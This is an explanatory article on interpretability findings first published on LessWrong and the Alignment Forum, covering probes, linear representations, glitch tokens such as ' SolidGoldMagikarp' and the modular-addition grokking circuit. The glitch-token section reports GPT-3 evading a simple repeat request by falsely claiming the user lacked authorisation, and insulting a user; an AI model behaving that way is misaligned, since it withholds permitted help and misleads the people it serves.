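# Interpretability findings first published as LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts

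## Background: what the posts studied and where they appeared

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Between 2022 and 2024, several of the field's widely used results first appeared as posts on LessWrong, a public discussion site, and on the Alignment Forum, a smaller sister site for research on making AI systems act as people intend. Some, but not all, of those posts later became conference papers.

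On the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, who wrote several of the posts, compared the work to recovering source code from a compiled program. The comparison is a good one, except that nobody wrote the algorithm inside a neural network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that engineers choose how a network learns but not what it learns. Training produces a very large collection of numbers that perform the task, and researchers have to work out how they do it.

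### From text to a prediction

Most of the posts studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Given some text, such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a unit of text from a fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of a word. Common words usually have their own token, while "nappies", an example from Nanda, splits into two.

The network first turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called the token's embedding. It looks up the embedding in a table that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has embeddings of 4,096 numbers, followed by 32 layers.

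What the layers do is easiest to follow through the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. The term comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At the start, the residual stream at a position is just the embedding of the token there. Each layer then makes two additions. Its attention part copies information from earlier positions to the current one. Its other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately: it multiplies the vector by a table of numbers, passes the results through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies again to get something it can add back. Writing $x$ for the vector at one position, a layer does this:

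$$x \leftarrow x + \text{attention}(x \text{ and earlier positions}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

Layers only add to the stream, so information from one layer stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. Because the final vector is the sum of the embedding and these additions, a researcher can split a prediction into the direct contributions of individual parts. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this technique at length.

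After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by one more table, the unembedding, to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. It uses the final position because attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones, so only the final position has access to the whole text. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the sum of the results. With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. To write text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again.

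Elhage and colleagues also considered a network with no layers, which only embeds and unembeds tokens. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Any prediction that uses more context requires layers.

The weights are the numbers in the tables. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers, or vectors of numbers, that the network computes while processing one input. The residual stream is made up of activations. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output.

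Training relies on the gradient, which measures how much a quantity would change in response to a small change in each of many other numbers. A training program computes the gradient of the prediction error with respect to the weights, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times. Interpretability researchers often keep the weights fixed and take the gradient of an output with respect to the activations, which lets them estimate with little compute how sensitive the output is to each activation.

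### Readable is not the same as used

A researcher with a copy of a model can inspect every weight and activation, but a list of 4,096 numbers has no labels. One long-standing way to interpret activations is to train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from them. To build a probe for sentiment, a researcher runs the network on many positive and negative sentences, saves the activations from some layer, trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on sentences it has not seen. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether the sum passes a threshold.

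One way high accuracy can mislead is that a powerful enough probe can calculate the property itself from much simpler information. Ferrando and colleagues describe checking for this by retraining the probe on randomised labels to see how much it can learn unaided. Researchers also like linear probes for this reason, since they can calculate very little.

Even if the probe is simple and the property really is there, the network may not use it. Similarly, the temperature of a car's exhaust pipe indicates fairly well how hard the engine is working, but heating the pipe doesn't make the car go faster. To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers change the activations partway through a forward pass, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the output changes accordingly. In these interventions, they may delete the property, add a steering vector (a vector meant to push the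 output in a chosen direction), or swap in an activation from a different input, which is called activation patching.

The two kinds of evidence have differed in practice. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, and measured how much worse its word predictions became. They found that how well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it.

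Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count black shapes on a grid and found mismatches in both directions between what probes could read from its activations and what the model used. In the last layers, a probe could read the total count from the activations at a single shape with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those activations between images didn't change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes did much worse at the same positions, but moving an activation from an image with two shapes into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2. The study used one small model, a synthetic task and 20 pairs of images, so it shows that these mismatches can occur but not how often they do. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) provides similar evidence by splitting activations into many component features and comparing those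 that matter only to a probe with those that also matter to the model. Deleting the shared features flipped the model's output substantially more often than deleting an equal number of the probe-only ones.

So an intervention is the stronger evidence, though it is not decisive. A crude edit can push activations into a range that never occurred in training, where the network's behaviour is little evidence of how it normally works. Other parts of the network may also compensate for a deleted component, making it seem unimportant when it normally matters. Ferrando and colleagues list both problems, which apply to several of the results in later sections.

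### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that networks encode properties of the input, usually called features, as directions in the space of activations. Linear probes and steering vectors work well only if properties are stored this way. The idea is older than transformers. In word embeddings from 2013, subtracting the vector for "Spain" from "Madrid" and adding "France" gives something close to "Paris", as if one direction stood for "capital of". Even then, the pattern was less consistent than the famous examples suggest. According to Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, one popular set of embeddings scored 75% on an early test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

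Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims, and a toy case with two features and two activations shows why they bothered. Suppose a network represents "this text is about a cat" by the direction $(1, 0)$ and "this text is happy" by the direction $(1, 1)$. The first claim, linear representation, is that the activations are the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A text with cat strength 3 and happy strength 2 then gives

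$$3 \times (1, 0) + 2 \times (1, 1) = (5, 2).$$

The second claim, linear accessibility, is that a weighted sum of the activations can recover each feature's strength. Here the first activation minus the second gives the cat strength, $5 - 2 = 3$, and the second activation alone gives the happy strength, 2. The first activation by itself, 5, represents neither feature, which is why researchers look for directions rather than individually meaningful numbers.

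A perfectly accurate probe can still make a poor steering vector, because the direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction for writing it. Adding $(1, 1)$ makes the text happier by 1. The result is $(6, 3)$, and the same sums as before give cat 3 and happy 3. The happy probe has the weights $(0, 1)$, and adding that vector instead gives $(5, 3)$, which raises happy to 3 but also lowers cat to 2.

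Now give the network a third feature, "this text is a question", with the direction $(0, 1)$. A happy text of strength 1 produces $(1, 1)$, and so does a question about a cat with both strengths at 1. Nothing can tell these apart, unless one knows that only one feature is ever active at a time, in which case $(1, 1)$ has to mean happy. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it is tolerable when few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues worked out how tolerable. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active in any one text, then on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough for linear probes to recover all the strengths to within a fixed error, and it is not possible to do much better. Because the number of features enters only through its logarithm, a few thousand dimensions could in principle hold far more than a few thousand features. (Non-linear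 methods need only about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions, so linear accessibility is a real extra demand.)

Whether the hypothesis is true depends on the version. The strong version holds that networks represent all their features as directions, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a claim of this sort almost certainly false for transformer language models. Well-documented exceptions include the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues object that no experiment could refute it, because any counterexample can count as one of the other features. They want researchers to name the model, layer, feature and data each time, and to say whether they are claiming that a probe can read the feature or that the model uses it. *The Linear Representation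 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the name covers a family of hypotheses.

Most of this clarification came after the posts. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. People who posted in 2022 and 2023 were working from a promising guess, and several of their experiments became evidence for it.

### The two forums and the other places to publish

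LessWrong began in 2009 as a community blog about human rationality, and AI has since become one of its main subjects. Anyone can create an account and post, but moderators screen newcomers. Readers vote posts and comments up or down and reply in public, usually within hours.

The Alignment Forum opened in 2018. The LessWrong team built it and runs it on the same software and database as LessWrong, where its posts also appear. The Forum has a more restricted membership. As of 2021, some 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum, according to *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, part of the Forum's guide for newcomers. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify. Replying to a complaint titled *the alignment forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator said that the team hardly ever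 accepts applications and mostly invites people on its own initiative.

Non-members can also submit posts to the AI Alignment Forum. According to the Forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members*, a non-member's submission appears on LessWrong immediately, and a reviewer decides within three days whether the Forum will carry it too. A post's appearance on the Alignment Forum therefore means that a member wrote it or that someone there thought it suitable, not that anyone checked the experiments. LessWrong also sorts posts after publication through curation and an annual review.

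The nearest academic equivalent of a forum post is the preprint, a paper made public without peer review, usually on the online archive arXiv. Moderators there check that a submission is on topic and looks like a scholarly paper. In practice, preprints differ from forum posts mostly in form. They have an abstract, a reference list and a permanent record of their versions, but no comment section. Workshop papers do get some review. Workshops are small meetings attached to a large conference, and their organisers ask a few reviewers for a fairly quick judgement on short or unfinished work, which the authors can usually submit elsewhere later. For a full paper at one of the main machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, several referees write reports, though they seldom rerun the experiments. The authors then respond, and a senior reviewer recommends a decision. This takes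 months, and most submissions are rejected.

A post can also include material that a conference paper would normally leave out. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* opens with an "epistemic status", a forum custom in which authors state how far they trust their own work. Nanda writes there that the main results took about 20 hours, and that he was confident in them but expected errors in the finer details. The post later gives a long account of the research process, including how the confusing intermediate results looked at the time.

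Posting suited independent researchers and trainees because it required no institutional affiliation or months of waiting, and a weekend's work could fill a post. The Alignment Forum advised newcomers in its guide to write up their thoughts on LessWrong for feedback, and researchers from the major AI laboratories were among the readers. Nanda was working independently when the podcast was recorded, between jobs at Anthropic and DeepMind. Several other authors came through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months of supervised work. For people in that position, a well-received post probably also served as a job application, though few said so in print.

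The forums were not the only informal outlet. Anthropic published the Elhage paper, from which the field took much of its vocabulary, on its own website. The field still mixes formal and informal publication. In their survey of November 2026, Barez and colleagues print representative citations in orange for formally published work and green for research that has not been peer reviewed.

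## Glitch tokens: anomalies observed in deployed models

Rumbelow and Watkins found the best-known anomaly in these posts while looking for prompts that make a language model produce a chosen word. They announced it on 5 February 2023, after two months' work at MATS, and gave the technical details in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023). With an image classifier, a researcher can start from random pixels and use gradients to adjust them to maximise the classifier's confidence that the image shows a goldfish. Text is harder because tokens are discrete. Rumbelow and Watkins therefore adjusted embeddings, which can vary continuously, while pulling them back towards the embeddings of real tokens.

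The method relies on neighbouring embeddings having related meanings. To check this, the researchers took two models with public weights, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021), and clustered the tokens with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of several centroids (the average positions of groups of points). Most clusters made sense. But when they looked up the token nearest to each centroid, the same few strings appeared repeatedly, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". The first two tokens include the opening space. Many of these strings were close to the centroid of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, which GPT-3 also uses. Web searches explained little, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute".

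Others had noticed the anomaly before Rumbelow and Watkins, who added a search of the whole vocabulary. A Twitter thread from three days earlier, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), invites readers to try getting GPT-3 to repeat the same token. One participant was already using the wrong answers to tell models apart, since ChatGPT reliably gave "distribute" and an older model gave "disperse".

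### What the models did

They asked davinci-instruct-beta, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. Simple text matching ruled out all but a few thousand. They then asked ChatGPT to copy out the rest in lists of 50, which left 374. They classed 241 of these as "merely confused". For example, "ysics" came back as "physics", the word it normally belongs to. They called the other 133, about one in 380 of all the tokens, "truly weird", but acknowledged that the boundary between the two groups was fuzzy.

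Rumbelow and Watkins asked the GPT-3 model to repeat the glitch tokens, using twelve wordings of the request. Sometimes the model evaded the request, with replies such as "I can't hear you" or a claim that the user lacked authorisation. Sometimes it substituted another word or spelled one out letter by letter. It also produced insults, calling Watkins an idiot in response to the string "?????-?????-". They estimated that about 15% of the completions contained " newcom", an ordinary token that the models could repeat without trouble, but had no explanation for this. The completions they quoted were selected from many thousands, so they show the range of failures better than the frequency of each.

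Some prompts gave different answers on different runs even at temperature 0, a setting at which the program always picks the model's most probable token and so should always give the same text for the same prompt. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the top candidates were almost tied, so that tiny rounding errors could decide between them. That is plausible, but glitch tokens may only have made a general problem easier to see, since one reader reported that OpenAI's models also varied slightly on ordinary prompts.

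The most informative test gave three open models a prompt with three examples of exact copying, followed by a string to copy. The controls were English words and random strings of letters and digits. The table shows the results alongside the tokens' distances from the overall centroid.

| Model | Weird tokens copied | English words copied | Random strings copied | Typical distance of weird tokens | Average distance of all tokens |
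|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 | 1.53 | 3.39 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 3.33 | 1.84 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

GPT-J copied every random string, so it had no general difficulty with text it had never seen. A random string breaks into short, common tokens, whereas " SolidGoldMagikarp" reaches the network as a single token. This suggests that the token caused the trouble rather than the text. Closeness to the centroid, the original clue, also proved unreliable, because in GPT-2 XL the weird tokens were among the farthest from it.

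### How a username became a token

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, using a vocabulary usually built by byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with the individual bytes that encode text, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, made up of 256 single bytes, 50,000 merged tokens and one end-of-text marker.

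Suppose the sample is "tin tin tin bin". The letter "i" is followed by "n" four times, and "t" is followed by "i" three times, so the first merge creates "in". Now "t" is followed by "in" three times, so the second merge creates "tin". From then on, the tokenizer turns every "tin" into one token.

Tokens can go unused when the model trains on different text from the tokenizer. If the model's text contains no "tin", the token "tin" is never used, even though the string was frequent in the tokenizer's text. If it contains "tin" but no "bin", the token "in" is a leftover fragment that is never used, because the tokenizer always merges it into "tin".

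" SolidGoldMagikarp" belongs to the first case. In their third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III*, the two researchers traced it to a user of r/counting, a Reddit community whose members count upwards by posting one number after another. The most prolific are listed on a leaderboard, the Hall of Counters. One of them, davidjl123, had made 163,477 posts, according to the programmer Simon Willison, and part of that name is also a token. OpenAI has not published the text it used to build the tokenizer, so exactly how these names became tokens is an inference, but a name repeated that often would get its own merges. Tokens are numbered in the order they were merged, and Lao Mein notes in *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (2024) that "GoldMagikarp" is token 42,202 and " SolidGoldMagikarp" 43,453, so both were added late. Other weird tokens came from the logs of games such as *Minecraft* and *Kerbal Space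 Program*, from the code behind an online shop, and from *Puzzle & Dragons*, a Japanese mobile game.

GPT-2 itself was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, not on Reddit comment threads. Lao Mein found no occurrences of the " SolidGoldMagikarp" token in OpenWebText, a public recreation of that dataset.

During training, the network looks up a token's row in the embedding table only when that token is in the input. If the token never appears in the training data, the prediction error never depends on its row, so the row's gradient is always zero and the row keeps its random starting values. Many training programs also apply weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step and can bring an unused row close to zero. When a user later types the token's string, the first layer receives a vector unlike any it received in training, and the later layers have not learned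 to handle it.

The unembedding table, which scores the possible next tokens, behaves differently. Write $w_i$ for the row of token $i$ and $h$ for the final vector in the residual stream. In the simplest form of training, each prediction changes the row by

$$\Delta w_i = -\eta\,(p_i - y_i)\,h,$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size, $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that token really came next and 0 if it did not. For an absent token $y_i$ is always 0, so every update subtracts a little of $h$, which lowers the token's score. The model learns never to write it. Since all absent tokens undergo nearly the same subtractions, their rows drift in the same direction.

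GPT-J has separate tables for input and output, so an absent token is untrained as an input and suppressed as an output. GPT-2 has "tied" embeddings, meaning that it uses one table for both. An absent token's row in that table does change during training, but only through its use as an output. Tying may be part of the reason why GPT-J copied so few of the tokens despite being the largest of the three models. It can't explain why the tokens are at opposite extremes in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, since both models are tied. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that different starting values might explain that difference.

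### Many of the tokens did occur in training text

The first post proposed, as a partial explanation, that the weird tokens had "very little involvement" in training. Many readers took this to mean no involvement. Lao Mein's *Glitch Token Catalog* tested the idea by counting how many of OpenWebText's 20,610 files contained each token from the third post's list. Some, such as " TheNitromeFan", appeared in none. But " petertodd", probably the username of a Bitcoin developer, was in 29 files, and the Japanese fragment "ーン" was in 635. The token ".[", common in Wikipedia references, was in 20,604.

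A token that appears in nearly every file can't be untrained, so undertraining doesn't explain at least some tokens on the list. This is partly because the list came from asking models to repeat strings, and a model can also fail at that when a punctuation mark is confusing inside quotation marks. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* describes the punctuation tokens as borderline cases. The evidence is also limited because OpenWebText is a recreation of GPT-2's training data, and GPT-3 trained on much more text than GPT-2.

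"Under-trained" describes the tokens in between better than "untrained". One reader asked a GPT-3 model for words associated with each token. For " gmaxwell", the username of another Bitcoin developer, it listed cryptocurrency, blockchain and mining, so it had evidently learned something about a token that it could not reliably repeat. For " attRot", a variable name from *Kerbal Space Program*, it gave unrelated associations with mythology.

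Some of the remaining glitch tokens are word fragments. The algorithm created the token " practition" as an intermediate step in building " practitioner". Lao Mein found only 13 uses of " practition" in OpenWebText, mostly misspellings, broken lines and rare forms such as "practitioning". A related discussion, *Found a really interesting pattern in GPT2 tokens*, notes that the tokenizer of GPT-4o, a much later OpenAI model, has similar fragments.

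### From a list of oddities to a test

By the end of 2023, forum posts had described a convincing mechanism for glitch tokens and listed examples found by hand, but there was no reliable way to find them in a new model. Land and Bartolo, both at Cohere, a language model company, published a reliable method in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), which they presented at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing.

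They look for candidates in the weights first. If the embeddings are not tied, they rank the tokens by the length of the input embedding, since weight decay or a small starting value leaves unused rows short. If the embeddings are tied, they use the shared drift described above. They take $n$ tokens that training is known to have neglected, such as placeholders or bytes that never occur in valid text, average their rows to get a reference direction $u$, and measure how far the row of each token $t$ points away from it:

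$$u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i, \qquad d_t = 1 - \frac{w_t \cdot u}{\lVert w_t\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

A distance near 0 means that the token points the same way as the neglected ones.

In the second step, Land and Bartolo took the 2% of tokens that looked least trained and tested each in three repetitive prompts. One prompt describes a device that always repeats its input, then gives a long run of examples containing the token. After that, the model assigns a high probability to almost any normal token. They counted a token as confirmed if its highest probability across all three prompts was below 1%.

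"Fishing for Magikarp" checked its indicators of under-trained tokens against real training data using OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose developers had counted the tokens in its training data. The indicators tracked how often each token had appeared, from the rarest to the most common. Prompting the model with 49,575 tokens, nearly the whole vocabulary, confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the top 2% of candidates found 175 of these.

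They reported results for 24 models, all of which had some confirmed tokens. Confirmed tokens typically made up 5 to 50% of the candidates and 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. The share of candidates confirmed ranged from 6 of 1,280 in Jamba to 2,450 of 2,966 in one version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5.

Some of the models share a tokenizer but were trained on different text. GPT-2 XL had 67 confirmed tokens, while GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2, which reuse its tokenizer, had 200 and 103. GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model were trained on the same text, had 10, while OLMo, which reuses that tokenizer, had 178. The mismatch explanation predicts this pattern, but the models also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled experiment.

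Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but in neither version of GPT-2, although it seems to be missing from GPT-2's training text. Absence from training therefore doesn't guarantee failure, at least on a test this strict. They acknowledge that the link between their indicators and model behaviour is noisy, and that tokens which pass their prompts can still cause errors elsewhere. Their indicator for models with tied embeddings is a rule of thumb based on how training probably proceeds.

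### Do newer models still have them?

In June 2023, Willison recorded OpenAI's GPT-4 reading " davidjl" as "jndl" or "JDL". Land and Bartolo could not inspect the weights of closed models, so they guessed at bad tokens from open models with the same tokenizer. They put these tokens in Python code as passwords and asked the closed models to reformat the code without changing any password. All the OpenAI models they tried from before GPT-4o got many of the passwords wrong. GPT-4o has a new tokenizer with its own bad tokens, several of them apparently from Chinese advertisements. Some candidate tokens also caused errors in Anthropic's Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3.

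Newer detectors mostly look for other symptoms of the same problem. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises three of them. GlitchHunter links tokens with similar embeddings into a graph and repeatedly tests the clusters. GlitchProber looks for unusual attention patterns and activations in the middle layers. GlitchMiner uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model most uncertain about the next token. All three need access to the model's internals.

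In *GlitchPatch*, the broadest recent count, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in ten open models, including Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and GLM-4.7, and flagged 12 to 20% of each vocabulary. These figures can't be compared directly with Land and Bartolo's 0.1 to 1% because the tests differ. Tang and colleagues flag a token if the model fails to repeat it, spell it or count its characters, and language models have trouble spelling and counting even with ordinary tokens. Dropping the counting task would remove 15 to 29% of the flagged tokens, depending on the model. The results establish that current open models still mishandle many tokens, but not that the problem has grown or that under-training causes most of it.

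Their repair method shows more about causes. It replaces each bad token with other tokens that spell the same characters, without changing the model or the text. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts. With different tokens for the same letters, it correctly described an icon library. Choosing the best replacement for each token fixed 85% of the failures on average, which is good evidence that the token caused those failures. Undoing the last merge fixed only around 40% in the three models where they tried it, so splitting a bad token doesn't always produce good ones.

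Tang and colleagues also write that the problem persists in Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 and GPT-5, but the sources they cite are weak. For Opus 5 they cite Hruss's *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), where the trigger is the phrase "see the below" followed by a dash. Those are ordinary tokens, and Hruss attributes the behavior to the model continuing the prompt as if it were an unfinished document. For GPT-6 they cite a user's report of endless repetition, which could have many causes.

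The GPT-5 source, Finke's *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), is more relevant. It examines gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released in 2025 and whose vocabulary of 201,088 tokens extends the one in GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card. Finke used the lengths of the model's embeddings to infer what OpenAI's training text contained, and concluded that GPT-5 had learned from phrases on adult websites. This reverses Land and Bartolo's reasoning by going from weights to data. One commenter objected that many things affect the length of an embedding, and that the argument depends on untied tables and a particular kind of weight decay. The tests on GPT-4o are firmer evidence about OpenAI's closed models than either of these last two sources.

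### How far outside observation can go

Anyone with a ChatGPT account could reproduce the failure Rumbelow and Watkins reported. Because the tokenizer was public, users could also narrow down the cause without access to the models' internals. The models failed on "rawdownload" directly after a quotation mark, where it is a single token, but repeated it after a space, where it splits into " raw" and "download". The change of tokens made the difference, much as it did in the later repair experiments.

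Why that token was bad could not be determined from GPT-3's behaviour. Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that " newcom" had a special position among GPT-3's embeddings, but they could not check because OpenAI had not released them, and GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no sign of the effect. Open data allowed Land and Bartolo to find a specific cause in StarCoder2, a model for writing code. They traced several long junk tokens to one document in the tokenizer's training text, which repeated filler text to show how long a Java variable name can be.

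Eerie completions were also easy to overinterpret. One reader gave a GPT-3 model a list of glitch tokens, described them as a coded language that something had invented to express its objectives, and asked for a sentence in it. The answer began "I am a powerful being". The reader then sent the same prompt without any tokens and got "I am a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential", so the theme came from the wording of the request.

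On 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, users found that ChatGPT could now repeat the tokens. From outside, they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had retrained the model, split the strings differently or filtered them. The older GPT-3 models still failed, so work continued on those until OpenAI withdrew them. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* page lists a later post by Watkins about "the final days of open GPT-3 research". Researchers can still repeat the measurements on GPT-2 and GPT-J, but the main record of the GPT-3 models' insulting and evasive replies is now the transcripts that people saved at the time.

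## Modular addition: reverse-engineering a whole small network

Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum published their study of a tiny network on the Alignment Forum on 15 August 2022, nearly six months before the first glitch token post. Unlike Rumbelow and Watkins, who studied a large model they couldn't look inside, they had trained the network themselves and could inspect every weight at every stage of training. They explained how the network did modular addition, and used that explanation to work out why it had learned to do so in such an odd way.

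### A network that generalised late

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported an oddity called grokking. They trained small transformers on arithmetic-like tasks and kept some of the examples back as a test. A network would soon answer every training example correctly but fail on most of the test examples, as happens when a network memorises. After much more training, it would abruptly start answering the test examples correctly too.

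Nanda and Lieberum's task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113, so 70 + 60 gives 17. The network was a single-layer transformer with a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) and an MLP with 512 neurons. Each neuron applied ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's input was three tokens, $x$, $y$ and an equals sign, and it predicted the answer at the equals sign.

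The network trained on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each step used all of the training pairs ("full-batch" training), so one step was also one epoch, or pass through the training data. Weight decay was set to 1, a strong setting. The network had memorised the training pairs by about epoch 1,400 but did not generalise until around epoch 10,000. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), the fuller account accepted at ICLR, reports these measurements.

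### Adding by rotation

The network had learned to do modular addition using trigonometry. For a whole number $k$, called the frequency, each number $x$ sits on a circle at the angle $wx$, where $w = 2\pi k/p$ and $p$ is the modulus. Counting from 0 to $p$ goes round the circle exactly $k$ times, so numbers that differ by $p$ share a position. Adding the angles therefore adds the numbers modulo $p$, without a separate step for the modulo.

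The embedding supplies $\cos(wx)$, $\sin(wx)$, $\cos(wy)$ and $\sin(wy)$. This is easy because the embedding is a lookup table, which can store any function of a token. The network then combines them using two school identities:

$$\cos(w(x+y)) = \cos(wx)\cos(wy) - \sin(wx)\sin(wy)$$

$$\sin(w(x+y)) = \sin(wx)\cos(wy) + \cos(wx)\sin(wy)$$

Finally, it scores every candidate answer $z$ by

$$\cos(wz)\cos(w(x+y)) + \sin(wz)\sin(w(x+y)) = \cos(w(x+y-z)).$$

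The last cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $z$ is the right answer. For each $z$, $\cos(wz)$ and $\sin(wz)$ are fixed numbers that the weights can store, so this step is only a weighted sum. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the scores.

Take $p = 7$, $x = 3$ and $y = 5$, for which the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, the number 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The identities give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78 for the sum, which is exactly where 1 lies on the circle. The scores at each of the three possible frequencies are:

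| Candidate answer | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The right answer leads by only 0.38 with one frequency but by 3.5 with all three, because each wrong answer that scores high at one frequency scores low at another.

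This matters more with a modulus of 113, because neighbours on the circle are much closer together. The trained network used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. When all five frequencies are weighted equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer. A network could instead use very large weights to magnify a tiny lead, but weight decay penalises large weights.

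The hard part for a network is multiplying $\cos(wx)$ by $\cos(wy)$, since most of its operations are weighted sums. Attention can multiply, because it scales the vector it copies from a position by an attention weight that itself depends on the inputs. Nanda and colleagues found two heads doing this at one frequency each, while the other two merely amplified the embeddings. The neurons also multiplied, which surprised Nanda. A neuron that computes ReLU of $0.5 + \cos(wx) + \cos(wy)$ outputs roughly

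$$0.71 + 0.70\cos(wx) + 0.70\cos(wy) + 0.43\cos(wx)\cos(wy),$$

and the last term is a product that was not in the input.

### Checking the explanation

The first clue was that everything in the network was periodic. A Fourier transform rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus waves at 56 frequencies, and a list without a pattern needs all of them in similar amounts. The embedding table needed only six frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of these, called the "key frequencies", and Nanda never found out what the sixth was for. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

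Periodic activations show that the ingredients are present, which is weaker than showing that the network combines them as described. The weights provide better evidence. Multiplying the MLP's output table by the unembedding gives one table that converts the 512 neurons into 113 scores. If the algorithm is right, this table should contain just ten patterns, a $\cos(wz)$ and a $\sin(wz)$ for each key frequency. Rebuilding it from those ten left an error of under 0.55% of its size. Each pattern also comes with a direction in the space of neuron activations, which ought to carry $\cos(w(x+y))$ or $\sin(w(x+y))$. In the direction for the cosine at frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues measured

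$$44.6\cos(wx)\cos(wy) - 43.6\sin(wx)\sin(wy).$$

The identity requires two terms of equal size and opposite sign, and in the network their sizes are within about 2% of each other. Across the ten directions, the predicted function explained 93 to 98% of the variance.

The researchers then intervened on the network and measured its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Lower is better, and guessing evenly among 113 answers gives 4.7. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing, while keeping only those directions halved the original loss. Deleting any one key frequency from the scores did serious harm, but deleting any other frequency did none. Replacing the scores with a weighted sum of five cosines lowered the test loss from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$.

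The improvements are small in absolute terms, since a loss of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ already means a probability of about 99.99998% for the right answer. They still suggest that what the formula leaves out was mostly noise. The deletions that hurt performance are stronger evidence, because they show that the network had no other way of getting its answers.

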